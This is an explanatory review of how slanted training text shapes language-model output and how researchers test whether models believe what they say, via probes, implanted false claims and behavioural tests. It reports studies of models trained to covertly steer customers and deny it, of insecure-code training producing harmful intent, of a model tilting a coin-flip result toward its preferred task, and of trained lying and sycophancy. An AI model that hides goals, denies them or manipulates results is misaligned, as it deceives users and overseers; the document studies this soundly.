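# How slanted training text makes language models produce slanted output, and whether they believe it

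## How slant in training text becomes a tendency in the model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely next piece based on the text so far. It learns what is likely from a very large collection of text, called a corpus, which includes web pages, books, news reports, forum posts and computer code. Much of that text is slanted. Newspapers have editorial lines, governments publish flattering accounts of themselves, and companies praise their own products. If a corpus contains a lot of text that favours one account of events, a model trained on it becomes more likely to produce that account.

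Whether the model also believes the account, in any useful sense of the word, is a separate question. A press officer can repeat a government's line without believing it, while someone who reads only press releases may come to believe all of it. A listener who heard only the line repeated could not tell which of them was speaking. The way developers train language models is enough to explain why the models repeat the account.

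### What pretraining rewards

Developers train a modern chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the much larger stage, they run the corpus through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer.

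Pretraining pushes down a single number, the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the standard formula. With p for the distribution of the training text and q for the model's own distribution, it reads

L(q) = E[ −log q(x) ], where x is a text drawn from p.

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to text that occurs in the corpus. Suppose the words "The new railway is a" continue with "success" 35% of the time in the corpus and with "failure" the other 65%. A model that gives "success" a probability of 35% has an average loss of about 0.65 on that word, using natural logarithms, while a model that gives it 5% has a loss of about 1.08. A probability of 35% gives the lowest possible loss, regardless of how the railway is actually doing.

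Training rewards accuracy where most writers are accurate. Most worked sums in a corpus are right, so a model predicts them best by getting sums right. Where most writers are wrong, or most are on one side, training works against accuracy. Kalai and colleagues list this as one cause of false output, since large corpora contain many factual errors that base models may replicate. They also prove that a base model will usually invent some things even if its corpus contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. One false sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model's training text was slanted, though many sentences that lean the same way are better evidence.

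### Topics, framing and claims

Slant is a consistent lean in what a text selects, stresses or praises, and a text can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true. A regional newspaper that covers every bridge opening and no bridge closures skews the topics a model trained on it will bring up. Writers who say "death tax" frame the same tax differently from writers who say "estate tax". A corpus can also skew the claims a model makes, for instance by repeating that nobody died in a bridge collapse that killed twelve people.

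*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses nearly the same division. Its instructions for sorting documents into left, neutral and right list language choices, political positions and issue coverage. The match is loose for political positions, which are often views about what ought to happen and so are hard to call true or false.

That matters for the question of belief, because only a claim gives a model something false to believe. A model that has picked up the newspaper's habit of describing openings has a generative tendency and perhaps nothing more, meaning that it is more likely to produce a certain framing in certain contexts, whatever it treats as true. Experimenters can measure this tendency by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the framing appears.

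### One model, many sources

A corpus has millions of authors, and a model that predicts all of them well has to produce different text for different ones. The usual way to write this down is as a mixture:

P(text | context) = Σ_z P(z | context) × P(text | z, context)

The letter z stands for a source, such as a ministry's press office, a particular newspaper or a type of forum user. The context is all the text the model has to continue, including the user's question. For each source, the formula multiplies the probability that it is the one writing, given the context, by the probability that such a source would write the text in question. The sum of these products is the model's probability for the text.

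*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression with an integral in place of the sum. Here z covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. The training data doesn't label these, but a model that minimises cross-entropy on enough representative text still approaches the mixture.

The weight on a source follows Bayes' rule: P(z | context) is proportional to P(z), the source's share of the corpus, times P(context | z), the probability that the source would produce the context. The context's language, vocabulary and apparent speaker affect the weight through P(context | z). For example, a question in Chinese raises the weight on sources that write in Chinese, and researchers have looked for this effect in commercial chatbots. This view of prompts goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit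 Bayesian Inference* (2021), which treats a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept and the model's output as an average over the concepts consistent with the prompt. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that examples in a prompt work by reweighting the components of the pretraining mixture.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 20% of what a corpus contains about some government programme is state-style text, meaning news that the government scripts or curates. State-style text describes the programme favourably 95% of the time. All other text does so 20% of the time. If the prompt gives no clue about the source, the probability of a favourable description is

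0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.35.

Without the state-style text, the favourable rate would have been 20%. If the corpus contains every state-style document twice, as can happen when many sites reprint one wire story, the state-style share rises from 20 parts in 100 to 40 parts in 120, or one third. The favourable rate then rises to 45%, even though the reprints add no new information about the programme.

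A prompt can move the figure further than that. Imagine an official slogan that appears in 28 of every 1,000 state-style documents and in 3 of every 1,000 others. A question that contains the slogan lifts the weight on state-style text from 20% to 70%, and the favourable rate becomes

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725.

The corpus is the original one, without the reprints. Only the wording of the question has changed.

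| Situation | Weight on state-style text | Favourable answers when sampling in proportion | Favourable answers when always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus, neutral prompt | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| State-style text counted twice | 33% | 45% | 0% |
| Original corpus, slogan in prompt | 70% | 72.5% | 100% |

The last column comes from the step that turns probabilities into words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the methods. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option. Sampling with a setting called temperature equal to 1 follows the model's probabilities, and lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, a 72.5% chance of a favourable answer becomes about 87%. Under greedy decoding it becomes 100%, so a user who asks a hundred times gets a hundred favourable answers and could easily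 think the system has a settled view, even though the underlying probability is only 72.5%.

Greedy decoding hides slant as well as exaggerating it. When the favourable description has a probability of 45%, it never appears. The tipping point in this example is a weight of 40% on state-style text. A third copy of the state-style documents would bring the weight to 43% and flip every answer at once. Real answers consist of many small choices in a row and do not switch this cleanly, but a handful of identical replies is still a poor measure of how strong a slant is.

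Post-training can strengthen a lean in the same way. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses the two common methods of training on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. When there are two possible answers, the ideal trained model gives each one a probability proportional to its probability in the starting model times the share of people who prefer it, with that share raised to a power of 10 or even 100. The paper gives the example of two synonyms, where people barely care which one a sentence uses but the trained model nearly always uses the same one. In the invented example, if 55% of raters preferred the favourable description, a power of 10 would turn the original 35% into 80%.

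*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews a series of experimental findings that post-trained models give more uniform output than base models, including one that changing the temperature cannot restore the lost variety. Uniform answers from a commercial chatbot are therefore weak evidence of how lopsided its training text was.

### Evidence that models track who is writing

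The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a small neural network against it using an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's writers accept one set of propositions, A, a third accept a different set, B, and the rest accept everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained the network on 10,000 generated articles of ten propositions each, with no writer labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A writer, 33% fitted a B writer and 36% fitted only a writer who accepts everything, close to the equal shares in the training data.

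The network also recorded the author type internally. A simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A articles, 89% of what it wrote was A-type. One network had learned incompatible accounts of the same toy world, and an experimenter could choose which one it produced.

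In real web text, a web address can identify the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address then made toxic output several times rarer than in an ordinary model given no address. The address also lowered toxicity in the ordinary model, though by less. That model had presumably learned the association from ordinary text, since its training data had no systematic labels.

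The cue can be much subtler than an address. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, studied loaded wording, such as "claimed" where a neutral writer would put "said". They took 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's edit history. Each pair contained a sentence that an editor had judged non-neutral and a corrected version that differed by one to five words. They had four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue both versions, and later did the same with the larger GPT-3.

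After loaded prompts, GPT-2's continuations contained more positive words (5.0% of all words against 4.0%), more negative words (4.9% against 3.8%), more strongly subjective words (7.8% against 7.3%) and more hedges. Patel and Pavlick found no significant difference in general topic or toxicity, and the effect was as clear in the smallest model as in the largest. The result is evidence that a word or two of framing shifts what follows, but not that a model adopts a particular side, since positive and negative words both increased.

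Loaded wording also affects newer models, including their decisions about medical treatment. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) put stigmatising sentences into clinical notes and asked models for treatment decisions. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms reduced the quality of treatment the most, and the decisions worsened steadily as the number of such sentences rose from none to seven. GLM was the least affected, while Qwen and DeepSeek showed a severe skew.

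### The persona selection model

If a base model can write in the voices of many authors, post-training has to determine which of them answers the user's questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the AI company Anthropic's alignment research blog, gives the current statement of this idea and credits it to earlier writers, including Andreas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents.

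In the formal version of the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including various guesses about the character who speaks as the AI in a chat, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, adding weight to the guesses that predicted its answer and taking weight from the rest. Post-training leaves a distribution rather than a single persona, so the content of a conversation can still shift which version of the Assistant appears.

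Marks and colleagues support this with two experiments on insecure code. Training a model to write code with security holes when users had asked for ordinary code led it to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests were changed to ask for insecure code. They argue that secretly sabotaging a user suggests a malicious character, while writing insecure code on request is consistent with a helpful one. If that is right, the effect of a slanted training answer depends on who would plausibly give it. For example, training a model to praise a government unprompted could lead it to answer as a government spokesman would on many other subjects.

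Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how context moves a post-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, towards a persona. They filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions as, say, a narcissist would, and recorded the probability of an in-character answer to the next question. As they added exchanges, this probability changed little at first, then climbed steeply, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula that weighs the persona against everything else predicted these probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas, including runs in which the researchers also altered the model's internal activations. Because of the steep middle section, a few more cues in a prompt can sometimes change the output a great deal.

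Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person comments, written from a fixed list of principles, into about 10% of pretraining documents. After identical post-training, models trained on these comments from the start followed the principles better than models that got them only late in pretraining or not at all. The benefit shrank when the post-training data did not match the persona in the comments, so including the persona in the corpus was not enough without post-training that supported it.

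Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Some of their own results show the Assistant's traits outside the Assistant's speech. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the base model mostly stayed near even odds, so post-training had changed how the model writes the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

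### A lean with or without a belief

Andreas concludes from the encyclopedia that if a corpus's authors disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, and that beliefs exist only for the individual authors it imitates. Marks and colleagues are also wary of attributing beliefs to the network, but they think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's beliefs. On either view, a corpus share and two rates of favourable description are enough to produce the 35% in the invented example, without any belief.

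Neither argument rules out that the model forms a belief. The mixture formula gives the probability of each text but not how the network computes it. One network might reach 35% because it has stored the fact that state outlets praise the programme. Another might have stored the programme's success as a fact about the world, rely on it when a user asks for a budget forecast, and produce criticism only when imitating critics. Both could give favourable answers equally often, so telling them apart requires a task on which they would behave differently. Post-training also weakens the argument from disagreeing authors, because it moves most of the weight onto one character, whose answers may be consistent enough to look like a point of view.

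## How researchers test whether a model believes what it says

A task like the budget forecast can show different things about a model, depending on what a belief is. Most philosophers who write about language models start from one of two views of belief.

### Two views of belief

Under the interpretationist view that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply to chatbots, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough (described in Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). This can be judged without looking inside the system. People already treat software this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini thinks a project uses one tool when it uses another, and corrects the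 prompt.

The main objection to inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour is that the same behaviour often fits several sets of beliefs. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer who knows what an animal wants can work out what it believes from what it does, and most animals want food and safety. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does little except talk, so researchers usually can't check its words against its other actions, as they could with a press officer who praises a new railway while quietly selling his shares in it. Economists address the problem in people by paying them for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it.

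Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model. On their representational view, a belief is an internal state with the right role: the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark to work out what to write. They set four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions with settled answers.
- **Coherence:** rewording a sentence leaves its mark unchanged, and negating it reverses the mark.
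- **Uniformity:** the model marks sentences about cities in the same way as sentences about numbers.
- **Use:** the marks affect what the model writes.

They also argue that a network trained only to predict text could come to track the truth because that helps it predict text, which answers the common argument that such a program cannot believe anything. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who track the truth, at least some of the time, because it helps them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes a small network that learned the board game Othello from nothing but lists of moves. Researchers could read from its internal state whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models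 act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

The representational view also has a difficulty, because a system might behave exactly as if it had a belief without containing any state that an experimenter could identify. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks (moving one piece to open a line for another). The program may do so because its search keeps finding them, even though no part of it represents "discovered attack". If some beliefs are like that, failing to find one inside a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

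### Three tests and a cake

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, borrow from both views. They train false claims into a model and measure belief depth, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. One false claim is that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

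Researchers first check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it. If the claim is a false oven temperature, they ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a sample recipe, and see what temperature it puts in. They also ask about consequences, such as what heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The questions least directly related to the claim call for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out at a different rate, so a model that has learned the false temperature should give a different figure. A second model judges whether each answer fits the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers drop answers that do not clearly fit either.

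Next, researchers challenge the false claim to see whether the model abandons it. In one test, they tell the model that it has just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they ask it to find the errors in a text that recommends the false temperature, 450°F. In a third, a second model argues against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The researchers also give the model more room to reason before it answers, in case it corrects itself. In one such case, the model wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

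The last test compares the model's internal state when it processes the cake claim with its state when it processes known truths. Slocum and colleagues need all three kinds of test because a model can pass one and fail another. For example, when the prompt asserted a false claim, the model often used the claim in tasks but tended to give it up when challenged.

### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates whether the statement behind it is true. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true-or-false questions about general knowledge. They ran each one through the model, recorded the activations h at the last token in layer 35, and fitted a logistic regression:

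P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts w and b but does not change the model. The researchers then gave the probe pairs of statements that answered the same question, one correctly and one with the implanted answer. They counted the implanted claim as believed when the probe classified the implanted answer, 450°F, as true and the correct answer, 350°F, as false.

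Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe learns whatever property separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training set, and that property may not be truth. The training examples have to be settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that settled facts tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, they retested a probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts. Its training set included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if they first trained the probe on some other negations.

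*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can mislead when its training data doesn't separate the truth from the answer the model is expected to give. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu applied such a probe to a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, and it scored an AUC of 0.006, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The higher score shows only that the digit could be decoded from the activations, and Jayabahu does not claim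 that the model believed or used it.

Slanted text creates a similar ambiguity. Among the statements typically used to train a probe, the true ones also appear most often in the model's training corpus. The probe may therefore score an official claim as true because the model treats it as true, or because the claim appeared so often in the corpus.

Some evidence suggests that a statement's familiarity affects how well probes work. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took simple true and false statements on which probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUC of at least 0.96. They then added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. The less a set of statements resembled ordinary training text, the worse the probes did. The researchers retrained the probes on the altered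 statements each time, so they attribute the drop to the model's internal representations and not just the probes. Probes therefore work best on the kind of wording a corpus repeats, but the study doesn't show that they score familiar falsehoods as true.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a related effect in models' answers. They asked 21 models whether statements were true, false or neither, sometimes after showing them a list of 100 statements about things that do not exist. When the list used invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), models frequently retracted more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the list. Lists about places and things from well-known fiction, such as the underwater city in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, generally caused fewer retractions.

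A probe that responds to familiarity can also make a model appear to disbelieve a claim it believes. Slocum and colleagues trained a second, stricter probe to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. One that they examined relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. Their machine-written training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which may have helped the probe identify the falsehoods. They warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim.

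It is also unclear whether models have a single representation of truth for a probe to find. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task mostly fail on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), however, reports that probes in Llama-3.3-70B carried over well between five types of truth, though they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once did well on all of them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) relies on truth probes but notes that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A probe result is much stronger evidence when the model's behaviour supports the same conclusion.

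### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test for belief using only a model's behaviour. They reason that if a model believes something to some degree, a single number for that degree should account for its answers to many differently worded questions. This number, which they call z, runs from 0 to 1 and is not observed directly.

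They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's details and judges whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judges whether a particular player is the werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

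Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to estimate how likely something was, as a number, a range or a rating. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. Most of these 13 specified when to act in one of three ways: a threshold (act if the probability is above one third), how bad each error is (a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm) or a bet (win two points if it happens, lose one if it does not). All three examples call for the same decision, since the bet breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, or p = 1/3.

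For each decision prompt, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

The constants α and β are fixed for a given prompt, while z changes from case to case. The constant β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. For example, with the invented values β = 4 and α = 2.77, the model is equally likely to act or not at z = 1/3, acts 94% of the time at z = 0.5, and acts 6% of the time at z = 0.2.

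The researchers estimated the constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, for example predicting the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and vice versa. For the most capable models, concordance (the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order) was about 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Giving z a second dimension, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

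In a harder version of the test, researchers estimated the constants without one style of instruction or one whole domain, then predicted the answers in the part they had left out. The best models remained highly predictable, while predictions for weaker ones got significantly worse. The best models' predictability is hard to explain if they have only learned a separate habit for each type of question. For these models, a single question asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so a researcher can learn most of z by asking that question.

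Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder think the weaker models can still have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

The method is suited to distinguishing repetition from belief, because a model that only repeats a claim should praise the programme in an essay and then bet as if it had failed. The estimate of z never uses the true answer, so a model could be thoroughly wrong and still score as a believer. But Smolin and Wilder tested how models weigh evidence they are given, and did not test claims learned from slanted text. They also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

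### Whose belief it is

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's beliefs hold across conversations and how much they depend on a single one. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to one case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from one conversation still helped predict decisions in another, but answers from the same conversation usually predicted them better.

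Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates for what holds the beliefs. The model as a whole is an awkward candidate because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs predicts it. The hardware is just as awkward, since successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, which they call a virtual instance. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers a thread, which continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through the conversation.

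Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread, but argue that two other candidates are hard to dismiss: a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all of a model's conversations. If post-training adds weight to one character, as in the persona selection model, any beliefs may most naturally belong to that character.

An experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the persona option some support. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so when asked. With users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. A probe for statements a model believes to be false flagged 94% of the denials to business customers. It flagged only 2% of the same denials on the free tier, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest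 that the free-tier persona might "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, testing a chatbot's default persona in English may not show what the same model would treat as true when it speaks as someone else or in another language.

### A working definition and its problems

Hollinsworth and colleagues needed to label thousands of statements as knowing falsehoods, so they could not wait for philosophers to agree. They say that it is hard to tell in general whether a model believes something, and count a model as believing a claim in a given context if any one of three conditions holds:

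- The context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the output of a tool.
- The model denies the claim under some pressure or incentive, but very probably states it when the experimenters remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model predicts a training corpus well, and could not do so without internalising the claim as true.

The last condition rarely applies to slanted corpora, because a model can predict state-style text well without accepting any of it. The condition about pressure is more useful when a model gives the official account to some users and a different one to others. It doesn't help when the model always gives the official account, because there is no second answer to compare.

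Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can safely assume in this way that a model's beliefs stay the same from one context to another. When they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, so a false answer about its identity would be honest. Other prompts seemed to make Gemini role-play. It answered one scenario, about a secret service agent, with stage directions about its own posture. In scenarios of this kind, it nearly always went back to identifying as Gemini after a message saying it could stop role-playing.

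A slogan in a question might lead the model to treat the official account as true for the rest of the conversation, or to write what a loyal official would write. Smith and colleagues add that training a known belief into a model does not solve the problem, because researchers still need the same kinds of test to check whether the training worked. They see more promise in models that act as agents, whose actions can contradict their statements.

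### Slant that is neither true nor false

All these methods work best on factual claims. Herrmann and Levinstein say researchers cannot test accuracy with a sentence like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there is no agreed answer to score against. Slocum and colleagues did not study value judgements, and Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude true but misleading statements. Much of the slant in real text falls outside these limits. "The programme is a triumph" is mostly an evaluation, and calling a tax a "death tax" may add no factual claim.

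Parts of these tests still apply to evaluations. An experimenter can check whether a model that calls the programme a triumph also recommends spending more on it, and whether it keeps its opinion in a debate. But the recommendation could come from a false belief about the results or from different priorities, and a truth probe trained on facts about cities may not reliably detect either. Smolin and Wilder's bets don't work here because they pay out when an event happens, and no event settles whether something was a triumph.

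Slanted emphasis is even harder to detect. Suppose a model has learned from the regional newspaper that reports every bridge opening and no closures. When a user asks about local bridges, the model describes three openings. Each sentence is true, a good truth probe would score it as true, and no opponent in a debate could refute it. The model might also give the correct number of closures if asked. An experimenter would notice the slant only by counting how often the model mentions closures when nobody asks about them.

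## Contradictory arithmetic corpora: which falsehoods training filters out

Mathematics has little slant that is neither true nor false, because a computer can check almost every answer. An experimenter can also write an entire mathematical corpus and decide exactly how much of it is wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used this approach to test whether next-word training favours the truth when a corpus contradicts itself. Under the mixture formula it should not, so if half the solutions a model sees are wrong, half the solutions it writes should be wrong too. Krestnikov found that this holds for some kinds of error, but that others appear slightly less often in the model's output than in its training text.

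### Two kinds of error

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on algebra, calculus and arithmetic problems with worked solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which comes to 2x + 15.

In the random condition, a program changes a step of the solution in a plausible but unpredictable way, so the solution might end in 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac. On the same problem, this rule gives 2x + 5.

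Krestnikov expected a difference because of how much a model has to store, which is what "compression" in the paper's title refers to. A false rule takes up about as little room as the true one, but random errors follow no rule, so a model would have to memorise each one. A model with limited room should therefore learn the true rule rather than the random errors.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference for truth

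The usual test gives a model the correct solution and one wrong solution, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. The test favours the correct solution whenever the errors in the training text vary. Suppose a model only copies training frequencies, and half the training solutions to a problem are correct. The other half either all contain the same error or are split evenly among ten different errors.

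| Wrong answers in the corpus | Probability of correct answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Correct answer's share against one wrong answer | Correct answer's share against all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, always the same | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten, equally common | 50% | 5% | 91% | 50% |

With ten errors, the correct answer is ten times as common as any single wrong answer, but the model still answers wrongly half the time and has no bias toward the truth.

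Krestnikov therefore uses an aggregate share, which counts every wrong solution that the error program could have written:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

Since each problem appears once solved correctly and once wrongly, copying training frequencies scores exactly 0.5.

Results on the new measure contradicted part of Krestnikov's argument. The first version of the paper claimed that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system takes longer to describe. In one experiment, Krestnikov had trained models on a mix of competing false rules. Going from two rules to ten raised accuracy on pairs from 79% to 90%, but the aggregate share fell from 48% to 39%. Adding rules had only increased the number of possible wrong answers per problem. The latest version withdraws the claim and treats compression as an interpretation that the experiments do not measure.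 It also withdraws the claims that consistent errors do better than the truth and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

### Which errors lose probability

Training filters out random errors, but only partly. In models with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the correct solution got 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This effect looks much larger by the older measures. Compared with only the wrong solution used in the corpus, the correct one got 77.6% of the probability, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of pairs. With a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution but not both, the aggregate share for correct solutions was 59.4%.

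Smaller models showed no such preference on the main corpus, though on the second corpus it appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more. The measure also gives scores that are too low for small models. One with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% after training on correct solutions alone, when it should have scored 100%. An error of that size could hide a small preference.

Training did not filter out the consistent false rules at any size. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% on the main corpus. It fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. On the second corpus, the share was between 49.3% and 49.9% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The same thing happened in ordinary prose. When Krestnikov swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme, models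 rated the true paragraph more probable only 46% to 49% of the time.

When the false rule is consistent, which solution a model prefers depends on how often each appears in training. When 60% of the solutions in the second corpus followed the false rule, the smallest model rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Each problem has only one false solution, so these figures are not inflated. Models gave random errors less weight than their frequency in the corpus would suggest. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%.

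The difference also appears in the answers the models generate. Krestnikov had 86-million-parameter models solve problems by greedy decoding. Those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. Part of that gap can be explained without a preference for the truth, because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, which can leave the correct one as the most likely.

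### Errors with a pattern the model can learn

Random errors and consistent rules differ in several ways. To separate these differences, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only the method of choosing among them. In one version, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined what to add to the correct answer, so a model could learn to predict which error would appear. Two other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn.

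| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's aggregate share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| From the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

Making the pattern learnable lowered the share from about 55% to about 43%. The result was similar in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Models of these sizes trained only on correct solutions scored above 96%, so a faulty measure does not explain the drop.

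The correct answer's share can fall below 50% even when it is more probable than the wrong answer that the false pattern called for. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability when compared with that wrong answer alone. The rest of the drop came from other wrong answers on the list. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may have become less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov cannot tell which, having saved only probability ratios and deleted the models.

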